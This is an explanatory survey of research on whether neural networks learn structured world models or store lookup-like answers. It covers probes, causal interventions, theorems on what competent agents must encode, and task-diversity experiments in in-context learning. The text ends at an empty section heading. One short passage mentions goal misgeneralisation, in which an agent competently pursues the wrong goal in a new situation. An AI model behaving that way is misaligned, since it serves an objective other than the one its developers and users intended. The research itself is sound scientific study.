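# What Makes Neural Networks Learn How the World Is Structured Instead of Memorising Situations

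## Two ways to solve the same task, and how to tell them apart

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Two networks can give the same answers on every example but compute them differently. One may represent how the parts of its world fit together and derive each answer from that, while the other may store an answer for each situation it was trained on. The difference shows when circumstances change, because a stored answer becomes less reliable the less the new situation resembles the old one.

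Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces the idea that thinking involves a model of one's surroundings to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. He suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. The newer question is when training produces such a model in a network that nobody designed to have one, and when it produces stored answers instead.

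### A street map and a table of turns

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a graph of Manhattan to train models on taxi rides. It has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is the stretch between one intersection and the next. Suppose a program must tell a taxi at any intersection which turn to take next to reach any other. A programmer could write it in two ways, and passengers would notice no difference. One is to store a table with an entry for every pair of position and destination, or about 21 million entries (4,580 × 4,579). The other is to store only the 9,846 streets and search them for a route on each trip.

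If one street closes, the programmer can delete one link from the map, and the search will find a route for every trip that is still possible. In the table, every entry that directs a taxi into the closed street is now wrong, and correcting only those entries may not be enough. A corrected entry sends the taxi to a neighbouring intersection, whose own entry dates from before the closure and may send it straight back. The table doesn't show which of its 21 million entries relied on that street being open.

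The map with its search procedure is an example of a relational world model, an internal representation of the parts of an environment and how they relate and change, which the network uses to produce its outputs. The table consists of lookup-like heuristics, rules that link a recognised situation or surface pattern directly to a response without representing why the response works. Many studies make a related distinction between a memorising solution, which stores the particular tasks or facts in the training data, and a generalising solution, which computes a rule that is valid beyond them. The two distinctions mostly match, but a heuristic can work in some new cases without representing why.

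A network trained on a few fixed routes can score perfectly without learning the map. Ten routes of thirty turns each require at most 300 stored answers, and representing the other streets would take up room in the network without improving the score. As routes are added, the table of stored answers grows towards 21 million entries, while the map stays the same size. We can use these counts to work out when a map would be more compact than a table, but we need experiments to learn whether training finds the more compact solution.

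### What training does and does not settle

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the training loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on average over the training examples. The standard method is gradient descent, which calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. In its basic form, the loss depends only on the outputs, so the same answer gives the same loss whether the network looks it up in a table or works it out from a map.

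Most of the networks discussed below are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words or turns in a taxi route, such as "north". For each token, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which a stack of layers revises using information from earlier tokens. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token. Transformers are usually trained on next-token prediction, where the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

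In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a game, instead of from a list of correct answers. It observes its environment and acts, and training makes actions that tended to bring reward more likely. The result is a policy, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Some designers give the agent a separate module for predicting the effects of its actions. Without this module, any model of the environment has to form inside the policy, and high scores are weak evidence that such a model has formed. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Melanie Mitchell, 2025) describes an agent that played the video game Breakout with great skill until researchers moved its paddle vertically by a few pixels and its performance collapsed.

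Mitchell's other example is a network that classified photographs of skin lesions. Photographs of malignant lesions were more likely to include a ruler, so the network learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy. The ruler is a situational feature, which means it correlates with the right answer in the training situations but may not elsewhere. A network that relies on such a feature instead of the intended one has learned a shortcut.

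Better-matched photographs, in which the ruler did not help to predict the label, would not remove the whole problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developers kept back from training. They trained systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, varying only choices that left the held-out score unchanged, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. The copies behaved differently on tests that departed from the training conditions. The training data had allowed several solutions, and a nearly arbitrary choice had determined which one each copy learned.

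Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. The preferred solution is not always the one that reduces the loss more. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested this in small artificial environments where a network could learn the same variable either from a single video frame or from a pattern over time. Each route worked when trained alone. Vakalis measured how much the loss would rise without each route, then changed the set-up so that the other route mattered more to the loss. The network used the single-frame route in both cases. Vakalis does not claim that networks prefer this route in general, but the result shows that the loss is not a reliable guide to which solution a network uses.

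An agent's goal can also be ambiguous, because several goals can earn the same reward in training. When an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, this is called goal misgeneralisation.

### Criteria for a world model

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Although its predictions would be accurate, they think it seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, so their criteria for a world model concern what happens inside the network.

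The first part of the network, f₁, turns an input into activations, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into an output. The input comes from the world through an observation process, α. A world model is a simplified description of the world, such as "the taxi is at this intersection", that a simple function g can compute from the activations. In symbols, g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state of the world w, where φ maps each state to its simplified description. Researchers must decide in advance which functions count as simple, and they usually allow only linear ones, which are weighted sums. A complicated enough g could work out the description by itself, so its success would reveal little about the network.

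That definition still admits trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them:

- The model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read the same description directly from the input. On a street grid, counting the norths against the souths and the easts against the wests already gives a rough position, so finding rough position in the activations would prove little. Li and colleagues make the same point about geography in language models: plain statistics of which words occur together already contain an approximate linear map of places.
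- It is *emergent* only if no equally simple function can read it from the output. A network that people train to label the sentiment of a text will represent sentiment somewhere, because the task all but forces it to.
- It is *causal* if the output, or some aspect of the output, depends on it. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Holding that unit at one made the network write positive text, and holding it at zero made the text negative.

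Real networks satisfy the equations only approximately. A general-purpose system may satisfy them for only some of its inputs, and Li and colleagues call this a local world model. Their definition is deliberately weak. It covers the current state of the world but not how actions change it, so a network could meet every condition by tracking which intersection the taxi is at, without representing which street leads where. A relational world model must also represent how actions change the state.

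### The cases in between

The table and the map are points on a range. The extreme of pure storage is "Blockhead", a system the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which passes for intelligent by consulting an enormous list of inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to characterise the sceptical view of language models. Mitchell describes a finer scale, from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, using models of the solar system. A lookup table can answer only the questions stored in it. A map can show which planet is nearest the Sun but not where that planet will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show both. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier.

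Trained networks often fall somewhere between the two, and one common mixture is usually called a "bag of heuristics". The phrase became popular through *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's activations encode the board, but it seems to compute that encoding from many separate rules, each about a small patch of squares. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell explains that individual rules are sometimes wrong and sometimes contradict each other, yet their combined effect is nearly always correct. For a network that gives street directions, the equivalent would be "if the destination is uptown and this is an avenue, keep going north", together with thousands of local exceptions. The Othello investigators could not rule out that their network also contains a compact general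 procedure. It is fair to say that such a network partly has a world model, and Li and colleagues suspect that the same is true of many networks.

### Four kinds of test

The most direct test is to put the network in situations that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data in some specified way. For example, investigators force a taxi off its route and see whether the network recovers. But behaviour alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it. A network can do well without having learned how the world is structured. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each a thousand rows high, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. A network that fails may still have learned the structure. In *World Modeling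 in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of a taxi-ride model that had failed such tests and found an accurate street map, on which the model sometimes lost track of its position.

Researchers usually begin examining a network's internals with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read some quantity, such as the current intersection, from the activations. A probe detects only that the information is present, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information that no later computation uses, including leftovers from earlier steps. A powerful probe may also compute the quantity itself. Mitchell observes that if the activations held only a compressed list of moves, a strong enough probe could learn to replay the game from it. Researchers guard against this by running the same probe on a network with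 random weights, a control that *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes. They disagree about how powerful a probe should be, since one that is too weak misses information that is present. For that reason, *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a probe's failure is much weaker evidence than its success.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe can read, researchers use causal interventions, which edit the network's activations. For instance, they might replace the taxi's represented position with another and check whether the next turn changes to match. This gives stronger evidence than a probe, provided the edited network still works in its normal way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an edit can violate that condition.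 If the activations for some category fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside anything the network normally produces. Such an edit may be harmless, or it may activate a dormant pathway that gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

It is less clear how often that happens in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four language models and found that interventions tuned by an automatic search readily used them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did under one deliberately restricted search on a grammar task. Their detector is unreliable when every unit stays within its usual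 range, so the low figures are reassuring but not conclusive.

A transfer test gives the network a new task in the same world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reason that how a model extrapolates from a little new data reveals what it had already learned. They took a transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately and trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet. A model that had picked up Newton's mechanics should have learned this easily, but the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law. The test doesn't show why the model failed. The network may have lacked the concept of force, or it may have held the relevant structure in a form that brief retraining could not reach. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), starts by noting that the reason remained unclear. A success would also be hard to interpret, because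 the extra training might have taught the network the structure it was supposed to reveal.

### What might tip training one way or the other

The most obvious candidate for what makes a network learn structure is task diversity, the number and variety of distinct tasks, levels or rules in the training data. Repeating the same ten taxi routes a million times adds examples without increasing task diversity. Developers can also change the objective by adding an auxiliary loss, an extra training target meant to shape what the network represents. If a taxi model must predict the next intersection as well as the next turn, the links between intersections directly affect its score. Architecture, the way the network's parts connect, may also make some computations easier to learn than others, for example by giving the network a running memory for tracking its position.

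Network size could favour either solution. A small network has no room for a table of 21 million entries, while a large one has more room for both a table and a map. Training length matters if a network learns one solution early and replaces it later, because the result then depends on when training stops. The curriculum, a chosen or automatically adjusted order of training examples or environments, could also matter. A taxi model could start with trips of one or two blocks, which require little more than knowing the links, or with a few long routes that it can memorise.

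## Theorems on what a competent agent must have learned

Some tasks may be impossible to do well without information about how the world works, however the agent was trained. If so, doing them well is by itself evidence that the agent has that information. Researchers have tried to prove results of this kind since 1970, and the recent results specify which information an agent needs for which tasks.

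### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is a device or organism that keeps outcomes steady while events around it vary. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of air traffic control, which has to cope with snow and mechanical emergencies. In their set-up, an event in the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes this entropy as low as possible.

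Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. This regulator is not optimal, because shifting some probability towards the response with the more common outcome would lower the entropy. An optimal regulator can vary its response to an event only when the outcome stays the same, and it could drop that variation without loss. The simplest optimal regulator therefore makes one fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from events to responses a model of the system.

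The theorem is much weaker than its title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, and they call those "unnecessarily complex". The mapping from events to responses that they do call a model could be a lookup table. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the mapping can even be trivial. For example, someone who wants to keep a room dark can leave the shutters closed in all weathers, which keeps the outcome perfectly steady and requires no knowledge of the weather.

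Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers every good regulator. An observer can always interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment that update consistently with new sensor readings. But these beliefs are part of the observer's description, and they may also be trivial. The theorem has to allow for trivial beliefs because artificial-life researchers have built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model.

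### Agents that cope with interventions

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know to keep performing well when its environment changes. They treat a change as an intervention, which is an outside change to the process that generates the agent's situations. Their theorem uses local interventions, which change a variable in a way that depends only on its own value. Examples are forcing a variable to a fixed value, shifting an object's position or turning every "yes" into a "no". An intervention can also be a random mixture of local interventions.

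They measure performance by regret, the gap between the utility an agent can expect and the utility it could expect from the best possible policy. If the best policy averages 100 points and the agent averages 95, its regret is 5. (Some training methods also use regret to choose levels for an agent to practise on.)

Suppose an agent is told which intervention has taken place and must act without retraining. If its regret is zero for every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine a full causal model of everything that affects its utility. This model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, even for variables the agent never observes. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct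 causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. For example, suppose a doctor should isolate a patient when the chance of infection is above one half. The normal chance of infection is 0.2, but an investigator doesn't know this. The investigator asks, for different values of q, what the doctor would do if an outside event had infected the patient with probability q and otherwise changed nothing. The chance of infection is then q + (1 − q) × 0.2, which passes one half at q = 0.375. The doctor's answer changes at that value, so the investigator can solve for the 0.2. Richens and Everitt use more elaborate mixtures to recover the rest of the causal model in the same way.

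This applies directly to shortcuts, such as when the network treated a ruler in a photograph as a sign that a skin lesion was malignant. If someone puts a ruler in every photograph, a classifier has to ignore the rulers to keep its regret low. A classifier that passes this test and all the others cannot be relying on the ruler.

The conditions are demanding, since the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. Its decision must also leave the environment unchanged, so the theorem covers diagnosing a patient but not steering a taxi. The theorem also does not guarantee that any training method will produce such an agent. Records of which symptoms and diseases occur together generally do not show which causes which. If nothing else in the training data shows this, a learner cannot achieve low regret under all the interventions.

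### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Their agent stays in one environment but must be able to achieve many goals there. They make four assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and these chances never change.
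- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state, and it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

A taxi fits this description if the states are intersections and the actions are turns, which sometimes fail because traffic forces the car straight on. A world model here lists the transition probabilities, meaning the chance p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

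The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. "Go to the station, then to the airport" has depth two. A goal can also consist of alternatives, any one of which is enough, and its depth is then that of the longest one.

The agent may fall short of the best possible policy, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time.

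Given such an agent, an investigator who can see only its choices can compute an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound gives these values for a few cases:

| True probability p | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
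| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.047 |
| 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.0047 |

At depth 11, the investigator may learn only that the probability of an event with an even chance is between about a quarter and three quarters. At depth 1,001, the error is ten times smaller. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals the probability to within 0.071, provided it maintains that rate on very long goals. But for a rare event with p = 0.01, the allowed error at depth 11 is almost five times p, so the agent may know nothing useful about that event.

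To extract a probability, the investigator gives the agent a goal with two alternatives and observes which one it pursues. Say the investigator wants to know how often a left turn at a certain intersection succeeds. Both alternatives require the taxi to return to the intersection and attempt the turn 500 times. In the first, the taxi must begin with a particular action, and at most k of the turns must succeed. In the second, it must begin with a different action, and more than k must succeed. The agent's first action therefore shows which alternative it is pursuing.

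When k is very low, "more than k" is usually the likelier outcome. As the investigator raises k, "at most k" becomes more likely, and the agent switches to it near the median number of successes. If it switches at k = 150, the turn succeeds about 150 times in 500, so p is about 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which is why δ appears in the bound. Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the opening action adds one, so 500 attempts make a goal of depth 1,001. The investigator needs to see only the first action, so the taxi never has to make the 500 turns.

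Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 500 random steps and questioned with goals of depth 10, the recovered probabilities were wrong by 0.17 on average. With 10,000 training steps and goals of depth 600, the average error was 0.03. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely on some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. These agents planned with an explicit model that they had estimated from experience, so the experiment is good evidence that questioning can recover a model, but not that one forms in agents without a module for it.

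*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The theorem also holds for agents that choose actions at random, if δ is below one half, and for agents that cannot see the full state. In the second extension, an agent can move at random after its first action and still do as well as possible on the proof's goals, because it has unlimited time and will keep returning to the right state by chance. The only skill it needs is working out which alternative is more likely, which requires knowing p but no planning. The extension also depends on stating the goals in terms of hidden states. If they are stated only in terms of what the agent can observe, the agent may not need to know the underlying world at all.

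### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove the opposite for myopic agents, which pursue only goals that the next state decides. A myopic agent can be optimal for every such goal while its policy contains no information about the size of any transition probability. It only has to know which action is most likely to reach the target states. If two turns are equally likely to take a taxi to its target, both are optimal, whether that chance is 0.01 or 0.99. On longer goals, the agent has to compare how likely different numbers of successes are, so the size of the probability matters.

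The result applies to agents that output only an action. A next-token predictor outputs a probability for each token, so an investigator can learn more from its output than which option is best.

### Agents that do not know which environment they are in

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that knows its goal but must infer from experience which of several environments it is in. In earlier theorems, including a 2025 extension of Richens and Everitt's result to actions that change the environment, the agent received this information as an input. Without it, the agent has to rely on memory, which here means whatever summary of past observations and actions its policy uses.

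Suppose every good policy passes through the same place in two environments, but the same goal requires different actions there in each. An agent that is close to optimal in both environments must then have different memory states in each when it reaches that place. For an optimal agent, the set of memory states from one environment cannot overlap with the set from the other, and the allowed overlap grows as performance gets worse. Researchers already knew that a belief state, a summary of everything in the past that helps predict the future, is sufficient for acting well under this kind of uncertainty. Yamin and colleagues add that any memory, however the agent forms it, must separate the two environments.

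That may require only one yes-or-no fact. To show that the memory contains a model of how actions change the state, Yamin and colleagues assume that the memory is enough to predict the value of every action for many one-step test goals. Those values are averages over the possible next states, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion.

They tested the idea in ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. In one version of the environment, the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. The agent is told which arm to reach but not which version it is in. A network given only its current position and goal succeeded in 19 per cent of episodes. This is worse than the 50 per cent expected from picking an arm at random, because contradictory training signals often left the network failing to commit to either arm. A network that was also given its last few steps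 succeeded in 88 per cent of episodes, and two recurrent networks, which carry a running memory, succeeded in 75 and 78 per cent.

Yamin and colleagues then trained a probe to read the version from the networks' activations at the fork. On the first visit it did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor reveals the version. After an agent had entered an arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97 per cent of the time for the networks with memory and 50 per cent for the network without. The recurrent networks still fell well short of full success. A recurrent network that received the version as an input did too, so at least part of the shortfall probably came from the difficulty of training such networks.

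### A lookup table can meet the conditions

These theorems assume an agent is already competent over a specified range of goals or conditions and derive what its policy must contain. They do not show that training produces such an agent. Gradient descent may find a policy that does well on the training tasks but fails elsewhere in that range, and the theorems do not apply to that policy. Richens and colleagues caution that they prove only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The definition of a relational world model also requires that the agent use it.

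The theorems also do not distinguish a compact model from a lookup table. The extraction procedure depends only on the agent's choices, so it yields the same model for any two programs that make the same choices, even if one computes them from a map and the other looks them up.

The experimental environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For each combination, an investigator who plans 500 attempts needs the agent's first action for 500 values of k. A table could store these answers in one million entries. With another 400 entries for how to get from each state to every other, it could also carry out the goals as well as possible. This table would meet the conditions that the proof actually uses, and the investigator could extract an accurate world model from it. But for each combination, the table uses 500 entries to store what one number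 could hold, and about 100 of them would have to change if the chance of a successful turn rose from 0.3 to 0.5.

A table for every possible goal would be far larger. By a formula Cifuentes gives, this small environment has more than 10⁶⁶⁰ goals of depth 11 with only two alternatives. No physical system could store an answer to each, so an agent that handled them all would have to compute its answers. That conclusion comes from the limit on storage, which the theorems do not include. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) adds such a limit to the good regulator theorem and argues that an information bottleneck can force a regulator to build a model internally. Whether a real network's size has this effect depends on whether the network could store a table for its training tasks.

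We can use the theorems to infer what information an agent's policy contains from the range of tasks the agent can do well. An agent that can drive ten fixed routes needs to know only those routes. If an agent can achieve long sequences of goals anywhere in the city, its policy must contain the transition probabilities, at least for events that are not too rare. If it also copes with interventions, its policy must contain causal relations that the transition probabilities do not determine. For instance, when two variables change at the same moment, the transition probabilities are usually consistent with either one causing the other.

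It also follows that if a policy is badly wrong about some part of the environment, the agent must do poorly on some goal or intervention the theorem covers, even if its developers never test it there.

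## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

The theorems do not show what kind of training produces a competent agent. To study the effect of task diversity, researchers train copies of the same network on different numbers of tasks and test each copy on tasks missing from its training data. Most of these experiments use in-context learning, a network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, will usually supply the French translation.

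Suppose a network trains on taxi rides from K cities, unlabelled by city. The network could store K street maps and use the first few turns of a ride to recognise the city, or it could store no maps and work out the layout from the ride so far. Storing the maps gives better predictions in the training cities, because recognising a city takes fewer turns than exploring it. In a new city, only the second method works. Researchers who invent the cities can calculate exactly what each method would predict, then measure which prediction the network's output is closer to.

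A network that stores the maps counts as memorising in these experiments, even though each map may be an accurate model of its city. The rides are always new, so the network memorises the set of tasks rather than a set of answers.

### A threshold in linear regression

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An example consists of eight random inputs and a target, the sum of the inputs weighted by w, plus noise. The transformer receives up to 16 examples of one task in a row and predicts each target from the examples before it. The researchers drew K such lists at random before training, and every training sequence used one of them, with fresh inputs and noise.

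They compared the network with two ideal predictors:

- The *memorising predictor* has the list of K training tasks. It gives each stored w a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the sum of that task's squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. It then predicts with the weighted average. A stored task with E = 1 gets about 55 times the weight of one with E = 3. No predictor has a lower average loss on the training tasks.
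- The *generalising predictor* has only the distribution from which the researchers drew the tasks. It estimates w afresh by ridge regression, w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the inputs so far, y holds the targets and I is the identity matrix. No predictor has a lower average loss on new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, even those midway between two training tasks. The memorising predictor still did much worse on these midway tasks, so the training tasks were not dense enough to cover every case. The network did better than the memorising predictor on new tasks because it had not reached the lowest possible training loss.

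Raventós and colleagues looked for a threshold by increasing the number of training sequences while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Extra sequences made the network more like the memorising predictor below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, but more like ridge regression above it, even though a standard run with 32,768 tasks already contained about 3,900 sequences per task. More data from the same tasks can therefore help or harm generalisation, depending on how many tasks there are.

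The threshold depended on the set-up in several ways:

- With 8, 16 and 32 numbers in w, it was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks. This is slow growth, because the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.
- Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.
- A smaller network switched between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised its threshold. Widening the larger network had no effect.

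To check whether the networks above the threshold just needed more training to memorise, Raventós and colleagues trained the small network for two million steps, four times as long as before. The threshold stayed where it was. With few tasks, the network approached ridge regression and then turned away from it. Up to about 1,000 tasks, the time at which it turned away grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. If this pattern had continued, networks trained on more tasks would also have turned away before training ended, but they did not. The researchers concluded that the networks above the threshold were learning in a different way.

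Later work has found similar effects in other settings. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) varied the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total at 1.2 million prompts, so each task had fewer prompts as the number of tasks grew. The gap between performance on training tasks and on new tasks still narrowed. This came partly from worse performance on training tasks in learners with fixed internal features, but mainly from better performance on new tasks in learners that could adapt their features. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically for a simplified model. Training loss falls with either 10 or 100 tasks, but the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

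### Clustered and rare items

Other properties of the data matter besides the number of tasks. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters followed by a ninth to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store the labels in its weights or, if the ninth character also appeared among the first eight, copy its label from there.

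Chan and colleagues ran two tests to distinguish copying from storage. To test copying, they used characters absent from training and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence. To test storage, they used familiar characters but never included the ninth character among the first eight.

Copying developed only when the data had many different characters and many "bursty" sequences, in which the ninth character had already appeared three times. As the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, copying improved and storage got worse. Storage developed more slowly with 1,600 characters even after the same number of appearances per character, so the fact that each character appeared less often does not fully explain the change. Copying also improved when the drawings of each character varied more. Variation makes both methods harder, but it hurt storage more.

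In these experiments every character was equally common, and no network kept both abilities. Word frequencies in natural language are very unequal and roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the item at rank r is proportional to 1/r^a, with a close to 1. When Chan and colleagues used this distribution with a = 1 and 12,800 character classes, the network stored the labels of the ten most common characters and copied labels for new characters. By the formula, those ten make up about 29 per cent of all draws. Copying declined at higher values of a.

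Some networks also learned to copy and then partly lost the ability as training went on. Researchers now call this transient generalisation. It is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises first and generalises much later.

### Four predictors for Markov chains

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains transient generalisation by examining the circuits inside a small transformer. The transformer's tasks are Markov chains, which are sequences of states where the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

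Take a simple weather example with two states, sun and rain. The training data come from two towns. In the settled town, the next day's weather is the same as today's with probability 0.9. In the changeable town, the probability is 0.2. A network sees the record *sun, sun, sun, rain, rain* and must predict the chance of rain on the sixth day. It can count in the record itself or use the record to recognise the town. In either case, it can look at how common each kind of weather is or at how one day follows another. This gives four ideal predictors:

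| Predictor | What it does with the record | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency counting | Counts rainy days | 0.43 |
| Transition counting | Counts what followed earlier rainy days | 0.67 |
| Recognition by frequencies | Compares the share of rainy days with each stored town | 0.55 |
| Recognition by transitions | Compares the day-to-day changes with each stored town | 0.84 |

The counting predictors start with one imaginary observation of each kind of weather, so they never give a probability of zero after a short record. Two of the five days were rainy, so frequency counting gives (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.43. Only one of those rainy days is followed by another day in the record, and that day was also rainy, so transition counting gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 0.67.

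Recognition by transitions calculates how likely each town was to produce the four transitions in the record. For the settled town this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0729, and for the changeable town it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0064. The settled town therefore gets 92 per cent of the weight, and the prediction is 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.84. Recognition by frequencies cannot distinguish the towns, because both have rain on half of all days in the long run, so it predicts the average of 0.9 and 0.2, which is 0.55.

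If the record came from the settled town, the true chance is 0.9, and recognition by transitions gives the closest prediction. But suppose it came from a third town, absent from the training data, where the weather stays the same with probability 0.6. As the record grows, transition counting converges on 0.6. Recognition by transitions converges on 0.9, because the settled town fits the record slightly better than the changeable one and the probability the method assigns to it approaches 1.

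Gibson and colleagues used K random chains with ten states each, in sequences of up to 256 states. With 128 chains, recognition by transitions came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while transition counting needed about 10,000 to become comparable. On the training chains, recognition therefore gives a lower loss at the sequence lengths used in the experiment.

Early in training, the network's predictions were closest to frequency counting for nearly every value of K. What happened next depended on K:

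- Below about 94 chains, the network moved to recognition by frequencies and then gradually to recognition by transitions. It never learned to predict new chains well.
- Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it switched abruptly to transition counting, which is the best possible method for new chains. Later it drifted to recognition by transitions and lost the ability to predict new chains.
- Above about 7,000 chains, Gibson and colleagues expect it to stay with transition counting however long training lasts.

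*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had already reported these four phases and found that network size shifts the boundaries between them. Gibson and colleagues also described the circuits and explained what sets each boundary.

### The circuits for counting and recognising

The network has two attention layers, each followed by a feedforward block. The attention layers let each position in the sequence collect information from earlier positions, and the feedforward blocks process each position separately.

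To count transitions, the first attention layer gives each position a copy of the state just before it. The second attention layer attends to positions where this copied state matches the current state, and averages the states at those positions. In the weather example, if today is rainy, it averages the weather of every day that followed a rainy day. Researchers call this circuit a statistical induction head, and it contains no information about any particular chain.

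Recognition by transitions begins the same way, but the first feedforward block then converts each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers. The second attention layer averages these lists over the whole sequence. This average, called a task vector, indicates which training chain the sequence came from. The final feedforward block combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the stored probabilities for that chain.

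To test this account, Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from one chain and replaced its task vector with one from another chain's sequence. The network then predicted with the other chain's probabilities, which is good evidence that the final block relies on the task vector to choose among stored chains. They also trained linear probes on the task vectors, and the probes recovered the chain's identity better than they recovered the transition counts. A network whose task vector carried the counts would have worked for new chains too.

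### A race between circuits

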